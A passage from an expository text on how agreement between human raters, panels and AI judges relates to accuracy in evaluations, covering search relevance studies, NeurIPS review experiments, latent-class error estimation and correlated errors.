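The stable part in the Spearman–Brown formula includes everything the raters have in common, including their shared mistakes. Suppose that raters are supposed to score AI answers for correctness, but they also give higher scores to longer answers. Correctness and length are unrelated and each contributes one unit of variance to the scores, and random error contributes two. Two panels of the same size, drawn from groups with the same taste for length, would compare as follows:

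| Raters per panel | Agreement between panels | Correlation of a panel's scores with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 13 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Larger panels give more accurate scores here because averaging reduces random error. But the scores' correlation with correctness cannot exceed 0.71, even as agreement between the panels approaches 1. If raters responded only to length, agreement would still approach 1, but the correlation with correctness would be zero for a panel of any size.

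Majority voting can increase errors on particular items. If 60% of people believe a plausible falsehood, a single rater gets that item wrong 60% of the time. A majority vote of 13 raters is wrong 77% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time, so two panels of 101 would nearly always agree on the wrong answer.

A second panel exposes a mistake common to the first panel only if its own members don't make it. For WordSim-353, the raters in 2001 and those in recent runs came from different populations. Wong and Paritosh estimate that the original 13-rater means have a reliability of 0.95, so another 13 similar raters in 2001 would have produced nearly the same scores. But Inel and colleagues' figures for single ratings imply a normalised cross-group agreement of 0.84 between the original run and the first of the recent ones. Multiplying this by the geometric mean of the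 two panels' reliabilities, here about 0.95, gives an expected agreement of about 0.80 between 13-rater means from the two periods. Hiring thousands of raters in each period would raise this only to 0.84.

### More items or more raters?

Extra raters cost money that a team could spend on extra items. For estimating a system's average score, the basic arithmetic favours items. With N items and K independent ratings of each, the variance of the estimated average is

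V/N + E/(NK)

If the team collects B ratings in total, N is B/K and the variance becomes (KV + E)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. A second rating of the same item reduces only the rater's random error, while a rating of a new item also reduces the error from picking unusual items.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion for machine translation. They simulated evaluations from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, comparing studies that rated every document once with studies that rated half as many documents twice. They measured the chance that every significant difference between systems in one study would have the same direction in a repeat. They recommend one rating per item, but warn that other tasks may have a different mix of noise.

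Later work by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology often favours many more raters. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) is about telling two AI models apart in a way that others could reproduce. The simulations start from real ratings of things like toxic comments. Model A's responses come from the same distribution as the human ratings and model B's from a slightly distorted version, so A is better by construction. The researchers varied the numbers of items and raters to see when a statistical test would detect that A was better.

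*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. For every dataset in the paper, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than 10 raters per item.

The scoring method explains much of the difference. Korn and Welty generally recommend more items when a model is scored on matching the majority label, and more raters when it is scored on matching the whole spread of opinion. A comment that 55% of people find toxic and one that 95% find toxic have the same majority label, and one or two ratings can't distinguish them. A follow-up study found exceptions. The cheapest design for scoring against the majority label used one rater per item for social media comments, but 40 for chatbot conversations and 100 for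 a set of items that people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness.

That follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), also corrects an assumption in the earlier simulations, which treated the raters of each item as a fresh sample. In practice, one person usually rates many items. If that person is harsh, the harshness affects all of them, and adding more items with the same few raters doesn't average it out. In the social media data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept the batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect the difference in majority-label accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

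All these simulations define the better model as the one closer to the human raters. They show how to get the same answer again from the same population, but an evaluation could be repeatable in this way even if the whole population were wrong about the items.

### Ranking search engines

Search engine researchers have studied disagreement between raters for decades, because their standard tests depend on people deciding which documents are relevant to a query. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examines whether choosing different people would have changed which search systems scored higher.

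The main data came from TREC-4, one of a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, a primary assessor and two secondary assessors independently judged documents for each topic, and 14 people took part in all. To compare two assessors, Voorhees divided the number of documents that both called relevant by the number that at least one did. This overlap was 0.42 to 0.49, so the assessors disagreed on more than half of the documents that at least one of them called relevant.

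Voorhees then ranked the systems using many combinations of the assessors' judgements across 48 topics, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. NIST reports an average tau of 0.938, which means that two rankings ordered about 97% of pairs the same way on average. The rankings were also similar in a further experiment on TREC-6, where the second set of judgements came from the University of Waterloo.

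Averaging explains why the rankings are so stable. An assessor with a strict view of relevance lowers every system's score on a topic, often by similar amounts, so the order changes little. Quirks that happen to favour one system on one topic tend to cancel out over 48 topics. But averaging works only if the disagreements are unrelated to the differences between systems. If one group of assessors preferred long documents and some systems retrieved more of them, adding topics would make each group's ranking more stable, but the rankings would still differ.

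Translation ratings show the effect of averaging on a smaller scale. In Riley and colleagues' data, two raters' rankings of the systems on a single document had an average tau of 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. When the researchers ranked the systems over all the documents that both raters had seen, tau rose to 0.69 and 0.85 respectively. Riley and colleagues infer from this reversal that the Chinese raters agreed more about the systems but varied more on individual documents. However, the comparison is uneven because averaging removed more noise from the Chinese rankings. Two Chinese raters who worked on the same documents shared about 90 of them, while two German raters shared about 26 on average.

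A high tau can also come mostly from easy comparisons. If half the systems in a test are plainly worse than the rest, almost any group of raters will rank them lowest, which raises tau even if the groups disagree about the best systems. For this reason, Riley and colleagues preferred a measure that gives a study no credit if it repeats only some of the significant differences.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, found signs of this problem when they repeated Voorhees's experiment on a more modern test. Eight researchers rejudged passages for 43 short queries, with two researchers per query. The queries came without any explanation of what the user wanted, so for "dog day afternoon meaning", one person might think of the phrase and another of the film. Overlap with the original judgements was 0.15 on a four-grade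 scale, or roughly 0.45 to 0.48 when the grades were reduced to relevant and not relevant. Tau between the system rankings was still 0.897.

Despite that reassuring figure, some recent systems changed rank considerably. Those based on large language models, or trained on their output, varied most, and several often fell under the new judgements. One of them, which used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search, fell significantly. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers have tested their systems on this collection so often that the systems have adapted to the original assessors' idea of relevance. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out other differences between the two sets of judges.

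The new judges' own rankings of the passages scored about 0.81 out of 1 when graded against the original judgements, as a search engine's rankings would be. The best systems score 0.78 to 0.80. At this level, a small lead may show only that a system is closer to one group's taste, and a collection that can still separate good systems from bad ones may no longer separate the best from each other.

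### An AI assessor

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used GPT-4o as the second group of raters. The 45 systems under test answered questions and cited passages to support their answers. For each sentence with a citation, human assessors and GPT-4o judged whether the first passage cited, ignoring any others, gave the sentence full, partial or no support. The human assessors did not see GPT-4o's labels on 22 topics, but on another 14 they saw each label before giving their own.

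| | Humans worked independently | Humans saw GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa (calculated from the published shares) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Tau between rankings, by precision | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Tau between rankings, by recall | 0.89 | 0.82 |

When people saw the labels, agreement was much higher on single judgements but lower on the order of the systems. A researcher who cared about rankings but looked only at the first two measures would have been wrong about which condition gave the closer match.

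We can't conclude from the table that seeing the labels made the rankings worse, because the topics were different and averaging over 14 topics removes less noise than averaging over 22. The higher agreement on single judgements is also hard to interpret, because the people who saw the labels were no longer an independent group.

In the independent condition, GPT-4o's label was more generous than the human's on 31% of judgements and less generous on 13%. Much of the disagreement was therefore a difference in strictness, which affects all the systems and has little effect on their order. This helps explain how kappa could be only 0.33 when tau was 0.88. GPT-4o could therefore be useful for ranking systems even if nobody should rely on its verdict about whether a particular citation supports a particular sentence.

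### Two committees for the same papers

Scientific conferences combine several people's ratings to decide on each paper, but averaging over many papers doesn't help an author who has submitted only one. In 2014 the programme chairs of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how much its decisions depended on who made them. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both.

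Of the 166 papers that both committees decided on, both accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about three quarters of the papers, and two committees rejecting that share at random would have disagreed on only 39%. Kappa was about 0.33. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence returned to the data and estimated that half of the variation in individual reviewers' scores was subjective, meaning that it reflected the reviewer's own opinion rather than anything other reviewers would also see in the paper. If single scores have a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.75 for the average of three. That would be respectable for most datasets. But if the averages follow a bell curve and each committee takes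 the top quarter, the two lists will share only about 64% of their papers, because many papers lie close to the cut-off, where a small difference in score changes the decision. The actual overlap was lower, at about half, though with so few accepted papers the gap could be due to chance.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than 9,000 submissions, up from fewer than 1,700 in 2014. The organisers made copies of 882 papers and assigned separate reviewers to each copy, but did not divide the conference's reviewers into two fixed committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the decisions differed for 23% of the papers. As in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the process. Fivefold growth had apparently not made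 decisions more arbitrary. The analysis also suggests that accepting fewer papers would make decisions more arbitrary.

Neither experiment shows whether the committees were choosing good papers. For outside evidence, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that had later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

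That conclusion fits the committees' decisions, since one committee also rejected more than 80% of the papers that the other rejected. But the citation evidence is limited, because accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation within them, and because citations also depend on a paper's topic and its authors' fame. A reviewer who valued careful work in an unfashionable area would look inaccurate by this measure.

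### When a panel picks the wrong classifier

Researchers often judge an AI system against the single verdict that a committee or panel gives each item. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) examines whether this works for classifiers, such as filters for abusive comments, which are programs that sort items into categories.

Rater equivalence is a proposed way of making a classifier's score easier to interpret. A researcher sets aside some raters' labels as the standard and scores the classifier against them. The researcher then combines the labels of one, two, three or more other raters and scores each of these panels against the same standard. The classifier's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that scores at least as well as the classifier. In one illustration it is 1.96, found by interpolating between panel sizes, so the classifier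 is nearly as good as a panel of two people. The panel's labels have to be combined well, because a poor method lowers the panels' scores and makes the classifier look better than it is.

Researchers often score a classifier against the raters' majority vote. Resnick and colleagues usually prefer to score it against each rater separately and average the scores. Suppose 60% of people find each of a set of comments offensive, and a classifier flags them all as offensive. It agrees with the average person 60% of the time. Against the majority vote of a large panel, it would score almost 100%, which hides the 40% of people who disagree with each decision. If offensiveness is purely a matter of judgement, 60% is the right score.

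When items have a correct answer, a panel seems to be a better standard than a single rater. In one of their examples, a classifier is right on 99% of items, but individual raters are right on only 80% of positive items and 70% of negative ones. The classifier scores 74% against single raters and 88% against the majority vote of five raters. Both scores understate its accuracy, but the panel's is much closer.

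Even so, a three-rater panel can put two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would put them in the right one. Resnick and colleagues construct a case with three types of items:

| Type of item | Share of items | Raters who answer "positive" | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear positive | 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Clear negative | 40% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Hard positive | 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

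Classifier A is right on 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.32 = 74% of all items, and B on 0.12 + 0.32 + 0.20 = 64%. A leads by 6 percentage points on the clear positives and 12 on the hard ones, and trails by 8 on the clear negatives.

Noisy labels shrink these leads. If the standard gives the right label with probability q, a lead in true accuracy becomes a lead of 2q − 1 times that size in measured agreement, because each wrong label rewards the classifier that made the mistake. For a single rater, q is 0.96 on clear positives, 0.90 on clear negatives and 0.54 on hard positives. A's measured lead is therefore

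0.06 × 0.92 − 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.0008

A scores 0.6152 and B scores 0.6144, which is the right order. A majority of three raises q to 0.995, 0.972 and 0.560, and the lead becomes

0.06 × 0.991 − 0.08 × 0.944 + 0.12 × 0.120 = −0.0017

With a panel of three, A scores 0.6314 and B scores 0.6331, which is the wrong order. The panel's labels are more accurate than a single rater's on every type of item, but they improve most where B is better. Three raters remove most of the remaining noise on the clear negatives, where B is better, while their majority is still only slightly better than chance on the hard positives, where A has its largest advantage. By the same calculation, a panel of five would also put B ahead, and a panel of seven would put A ahead by only 0.0013.

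Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps are small. If the two classifiers' mistakes were unrelated within each type of item, a researcher would need several hundred thousand items to detect the three-rater panel's false lead for B, and even more to detect the single rater's correct lead for A. In an ordinary study with a few thousand items, the winner under either method would be nearly random. The larger practical problem is that both methods reduce A's real lead of ten percentage points to almost nothing, because A excels on the hard items, where the raters' labels carry the least information.

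## What agreement implies about accuracy when errors are independent

In Resnick and colleagues' example, wrong labels shrank the better classifier's lead by a factor of 2q − 1, where q is the chance that a label is right. The same factor connects the agreement between two groups with their accuracy. If two people who can't communicate keep giving the same answers, a likely explanation is that both can tell what the right answers are. Four premises turn this idea into a calculation:

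1. Each item has one correct answer.
2. Each group is right more often than chance.
3. The groups' errors are independent. For anyone who knows the correct answer, learning that one group got an item wrong doesn't change the chance that the other did.
4. A group is equally accurate on every item and in every category.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since separate groups can make the same mistakes. The effect of that failure is easier to see after working out what agreement would imply if errors were independent.

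### Two groups

Suppose groups X and Y give yes-or-no ratings, such as whether a sentence contains an error. X is right with probability p and Y with probability q. (A group's rating can be one member's answer or a panel's majority vote, as long as the researcher uses the same kind throughout.) There is only one wrong answer to give, so the groups agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of agreement is

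A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Each bracket measures a group's skill above chance. It is 0 for a group that guesses by tossing a coin and 1 for a group that is always right. When half the items belong to each category, 2A − 1 is also Cohen's kappa, so kappa equals the product of the two brackets.

If X is right 80% of the time and Y 70%, they agree on 0.56 + 0.06 = 62% of items. Agreement is this low even though both groups are fairly accurate, because a mistake by either one usually produces a disagreement.

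A researcher who sees only the 62% agreement can't recover the accuracies of 80% and 70%. The equation gives only the product of the brackets, 0.24, which is also consistent with two groups that are each right about 74.5% of the time, or with one group that is always right and another that is right 62% of the time. Still, if both groups are better than chance, each must be right at least 62% of the time, and at least one must be right about 74.5% of the time or more.

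If the researcher knows one group's accuracy, the equation gives the other's. In the Gemini study, individual raters matched the gold labels 75.1% of the time. If the gold labels were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the raters' true accuracy would be about 78%. Errors in the gold labels would then have made the raters look slightly less accurate than they were.

This correction depends heavily on independence. Resnick and colleagues describe a classifier that matches 90% of gold labels that are themselves 90% accurate. The classifier must be perfect if its errors are independent of those in the labels, but it is right only 80% of the time if it repeats every mistake in them.

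By the same arithmetic, when X and Y agree, they are right 0.56/0.62 = 90% of the time. When they disagree, X is right 63% of the time. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. With four possible answers and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, X and Y are right 97% of the time when they agree.

### Three groups

Now add a group Z that is right 90% of the time. It agrees with X on 74% of items and with Y on 66%. Writing r for Z's accuracy, the researcher has three equations:

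(2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 0.24

(2p − 1)(2r − 1) = 0.48

(2q − 1)(2r − 1) = 0.32

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36, so 2p − 1 is 0.6 and p is 0.8. The same steps give q = 0.7 and r = 0.9, so the researcher has recovered all three accuracies without an answer key.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tested this solution on three programs that sort noun phrases into categories, such as deciding whether "Monongahela" is a river. One program used the adjectives that appear with a phrase, another used the verbs, and the third used the other words around it. Each of the 15 categories had about 20,000 labelled phrases, so the team could hide the labels, estimate each program's error rate from agreement alone, and then check the estimates against the labels. The estimates differed from the true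 error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average.

A miss of that size could be a large part of the true error rate, which was below 10% in some categories. Some estimates also fell outside the range from 0 to 50%, where the true rates were known to lie. Platanios and colleagues blame errors that the programs had in common.

Impossible estimates can also come from too little data. With 200 items, each agreement figure in the example has a standard error of about three percentage points. If the agreement between X and Y came out three points too low and the other two figures three points too high, Z's estimated accuracy would be 103%. The problem gets worse when the groups' accuracy is close to chance, because the calculation then divides by a number near zero.

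Physicists judge atomic clocks in much the same way, by comparing three of them, because they have no perfect clock to use as a reference. If two clocks' errors are unrelated, the variance of the difference between their readings is the sum of their variances. Suppose this variance is 5 for clocks A and B, 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C. Then A's variance is (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1, and B's and C's are 4 and 9. Physicists call this method the three-cornered hat. Earth scientists use a similar method, triple collocation, to estimate the errors in wind speeds from a satellite, a buoy and a weather model.

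Machine-learning researchers have adapted the idea to estimate a model's error rate on data without labels. Liang (2017) describes a version that splits each input into three parts, or "views", which are independent once the correct label is known. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) uses three language models at a time. Each model judges the other two, to try to identify the worst of the three. Repeating this with different trios produces a ranking, but not an estimate of how accurate each model is. The ranking closely matched the true one in tests on summaries, multiple-choice questions and dialogue.

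### The mirror solution

The equation (2p − 1)² = 0.36 has a second solution, 2p − 1 = −0.6. In that case X is right 20% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%, and the groups would still agree with one another just as often. Swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout leaves every agreement unchanged, so the researcher can't find out which solution is true by adding more items or more groups.

The premise that each group beats chance rules out this mirror solution, but agreement can't provide evidence for that premise. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two raters who always give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions would agree perfectly. Deliberate sabotage is rare, but raters can also do worse than chance because they read a scale upside down or because a popular misconception misleads them on all the items. If every group had the same problem,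 the calculation would still make them all look better than chance.

To choose between the two solutions, the researcher only needs to know that one group is better than chance. Any group that agrees with it more than half the time must also be better than chance. The researcher can check the first group on 20 items with known answers. A group that is right 80% of the time will get more than half of them right about 99.7% of the time, while a group that is right 20% of the time will almost never do so. The remaining risk is that a group does well on these items, which tend to be easy, but worse than chance on the rest.

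### Different error rates for different answers

The fourth premise, constant accuracy, is false for many tasks. People looking for rare problems usually miss real ones far more often than they report false ones. In an example from Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988), three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The readers looked for pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining of the lungs. Each pair of readers agreed on at least 93% of the men.

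Applied to the published counts, the simple three-group calculation gives accuracies of 97.9%, 95.2% and 98.0%. When Walter and Irwig allowed each reader to have one error rate for affected men and another for unaffected men, the result was much less reassuring:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among unaffected men | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed cases | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
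| Missed cases, if the majority is always right | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

The simple calculation was roughly right about overall accuracy, because only about 5% of the men were affected. But it didn't show that readers 1 and 3 probably missed about a quarter of the cases, and reader 2 more than a third.

The last row of the table is lower because a man counts as affected there only if at least two readers said so. The estimates in the rows above imply that the majority would miss about 19% of affected men. A reader who missed the same men would be counted as right. The estimated miss rates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Walter and Irwig add that errors shared by readers 1 and 3 would also fit the results.

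Three readers' answers can reveal each reader's error rates because they provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Each X-ray produces one of eight patterns of yes and no, and the shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are two error rates for each reader and the share of men who are affected. Two readers would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

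Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, show that the product rule survives in a slightly different form. Let θ be the share of items that are truly positive, s the share of positives that a group correctly flags, and c the share of negatives that it correctly passes. If we score each flag as 1 and each pass as 0, the covariance between the groups' ratings is

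θ(1 − θ)(s₁ + c₁ − 1)(s₂ + c₂ − 1)

The average of s and c is called balanced accuracy, and each bracket is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. A rater who passes everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a bracket of zero, however rare the positives are. But if three groups passed every sentence, they would agree completely, and the simple equation would put their accuracy at 100%.

The factor θ(1 − θ) is also the main reason kappa fell so steeply in Bland's example when errors became rarer but the raters' skill stayed the same. This factor drops from 0.25 when half the sentences contain errors to less than 0.05 when one in twenty does.

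A researcher can rank three or more groups by balanced accuracy from the covariances alone, without knowing θ. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, find θ from how the ratings of three groups vary together. They then separate s from c by combining θ with how often each group says yes. The method needs at least three groups whose balanced accuracy isn't 50%, and it excludes the mirror solution by assuming that most of the groups are better than chance.

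### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known method of this kind in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate how often individual doctors made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true entries. Their model gives each rater a separate set of error rates for each true category. If the categories are A, B and C, for example, it estimates how often a rater labels a true A as B and how often the same rater labels it as C.

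The procedure usually starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's error rates as if the current guesses were right, and uses those rates to calculate a new probability for each possible answer to each item. These two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Parisi and colleagues warn that the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best, particularly if the majority vote was a poor starting point.

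Passonneau and Carpenter work through a small case, restated here in terms of sentences that may contain errors. One sentence in five contains an error, and three raters have these habits:

| | Flags a sentence with an error | Flags a correct sentence | Verdict on this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | error |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | error |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | fine |

The probability that a sentence contains an error and gets these three verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it is correct and gets the same verdicts is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The chance that this sentence contains an error is therefore only 11%, even though two of the three raters flagged it. This is because both of those raters often flag correct sentences, and the third rarely misses an error.

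Passonneau and Carpenter used the model on crowd workers' judgements of which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 judgements per sentence. For most sentences, the model assigned a high probability to one sense, including many sentences for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. However, the model calculates these probabilities by assuming that the raters' errors are independent, so they are only as reliable as that assumption.

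Greater flexibility also requires more data. Walter and Irwig describe one of Dawid and Skene's examples, in which five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The model has 12 error rates per anaesthetist and three unknown shares of patients, or 63 quantities to estimate. Walter and Irwig expect such estimates to be very unstable unless the sample is very large.

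Separate error rates for each category don't account for some items being harder than others. Suppose every group rates three quarters of the items correctly and tosses a coin for the rest. Each group is right on 87.5% of items, and any two groups agree on 87.5%. The mistakes are all on the hard items, where two groups are more likely to make the same mistake. The simple calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over all the items, so it overestimates accuracy at 93%. The same bias can appear within each category of the Dawid–Skene model, which treats blatant and subtle errors as equally easy to find.

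### Two groups and two batches of items

A researcher with only two groups of raters can make up for the missing third by using two batches of items. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how this works for two medical tests used in two populations. The six unknowns are the tests' four error rates and the share of infected people in each population. Each population supplies three independent numbers, for a total of six, and Hui and Walter give formulas for the solution.

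The populations must have different rates of disease. Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, called Mantoux and Tine, in a school district and in a sanatorium:

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |

Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had the disease. When hardly anyone is infected, nearly all disagreements between the tests are false alarms by one test. When most people are infected, most disagreements are cases that one test missed. Comparing the two populations therefore separates the two kinds of error. Hui and Walter estimated that Mantoux gave false alarms for 0.7% of uninfected people and missed 3.4% of infected people, compared with 1.6%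 and 3.1% for Tine.

In this case the estimates could be checked against something close to ground truth, because doctors had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis they had confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. Mantoux missed 3.0% of these patients and Tine missed 3.3%, close to the estimates. This is encouraging, but the patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and the comparison doesn't cover false alarms.

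A team that checks AI answers could copy this design by giving both groups of raters the same two batches, one from an unreliable model and one from a better model. The team would need to know only that the batches had different error rates, not what those rates were.

The weak point is the assumption that each group of raters has the same error rates in both batches. Raters may miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors than of a weak model's, because the stronger model's errors are subtler. Walter and Irwig mention a researcher who argued that where the parasitic disease schistosomiasis is more common, infections are also heavier, so a test misses a smaller share of them. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, warns that if a test performs differently in two groups of animals, a single estimate for both will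 be too high for one and too low for the other.

Despite these problems, methods derived from Hui and Walter's have become routine in veterinary medicine. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of tests for a pig disease, reports that the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends them for validating diagnostic tests, but cautions that the estimates always depend to some extent on the researcher's choice of statistical model.

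### If there is no correct answer

Whether an animal has tuberculosis has a correct answer, but the calculation also produces an accuracy figure for items that have none. Suppose that in every group, 70% of people find each joke in one half of a set funny, and 30% find each joke in the other half funny. Two people from different groups will agree on 58% of the jokes on average. With three groups, the equations give everyone an accuracy of 70%, although nobody has made a mistake.

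Resnick and colleagues suggest that this is the normal situation. In their view, when nobody can observe the truth, it is usually because the concept is subjective. If so, the method works best when the truth can be observed, and researchers have less need for it in those cases.

That objection goes too far for many of the tasks in which people check AI output, such as whether a cited study exists or a date is correct. But it has merit for borderline items in tasks that seem factual. Walter and Irwig note that a disease may be a matter of degree, with no sharp line between healthy and ill. If three readers all draw the line in the same place, the model's estimates of their accuracy will be relative to that line, and they can't show whether a stricter or looser one would have been better for the patients.

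### What disagreement rules out

Some conclusions don't require independence or better-than-chance raters. If two groups give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. When X and Y disagree on 38% of items, their error rates must therefore add up to at least 38%, so their average accuracy can't be above 81% (it was 75% in the example). The lower limit of 19% is much less useful. It follows because one group must be right on each item where they disagree, but both could be wrong wherever they agree.

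With three groups and yes-or-no ratings, the tightest upper limit of this kind on the groups' average accuracy is their average score against the majority vote. This limit holds because, on each item, the number of groups that are wrong is at least the number in the minority. For X, Y and Z the limit is 83.7%, compared with a true average of 80%. Scoring raters against the majority therefore gives a valid upper limit on their average accuracy but a poor estimate of it.

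Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, develops this kind of reasoning into an alarm for AI judges. The alarm goes off when no possible answer key would allow every judge to meet a required standard. One example uses 25 pairs of AI answers from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. One judge was the combined vote of the people who created the test, and the other was GPT-4:

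| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators' vote | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose each judge must be right on more than two thirds of the pairs in each category. GPT-4 called only three pairs ties, so it could meet this standard only if the answer key contained at most four ties. It chose the first answer only four times, so the key could contain at most five pairs in which the first answer was better. The creators chose the second answer ten times, so the key could contain at most 14 pairs in which the second answer was better. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 pairs, so at least one judge must fall short in at least one category.

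The totals don't support Corrada-Emmanuel's much stronger claim that the alarm would go off for any standard above 46%. If the correct answers were split 6, 15 and 4 across the categories, both judges could be right on at least two thirds of the items in each category.

Corrada-Emmanuel also proposes that anyone who builds an answer key from experts' judgements should report what the experts' disagreements imply about their accuracy. For example, the human experts who rated MT-Bench agreed with one another about 80% of the time, so if each comparison has a correct answer, their average accuracy can't be above 90%.

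An alarm of this kind can't detect a mistake that all the judges make on the same item, but logical links between items can sometimes reveal one. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), a later paper with the same main title, uses rules such as that a thing can belong to only one of several categories. A classifier that breaks a rule must have made at least one error. The paper combines these rules with the assumption that classifiers which agree are more likely to be right. Its estimates on four datasets came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies.

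Two groups of raters can agree on judgments that contradict each other. Suppose one sentence in a batch gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, another gives 1937, and both groups accept both sentences. The groups agree completely, but each has accepted at least one false sentence.

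## Errors that separate groups share

The two groups that accepted both dates for the bridge made the same mistake, even though they may have had no members in common. A researcher can easily check that nobody is in both groups, but ensuring that their errors are independent is much harder, because people who have never met can follow the same bad guidelines, believe the same myth or read the same misleading web page.

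### Trick items

Suppose two separate groups of raters answer yes-or-no questions. On 80% of the questions, raters in both groups are right 90% of the time. The other 20% are trick questions, on which they are right only 10% of the time. A real trick question is "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but according to *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), the majority of a crowd often answers yes.

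If one rater from each group answers every question, the results are:

| | Ordinary items | Trick items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 1% | 65% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 81% | 17% |
| They disagree | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The two groups agree on 82% of items. A researcher who assumes that their errors are independent and that the groups are equally good would calculate 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, take the square root to get 0.8, and conclude that each group is right (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of the time. Each group is actually right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Two groups with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on only 62% of items.

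The researcher would also put too much trust in the answers the raters agree on. The independence calculation implies that 99% of these are right, but only 79% are.

Adding a third group with the same weaknesses wouldn't help. It would agree with each of the others on 82% of items, so the three-group calculation would also estimate each group's accuracy at 90%. Panels would make the problem harder to see, because two panels of 13 raters would agree on more than 99.9% of items but be right on only 80%.

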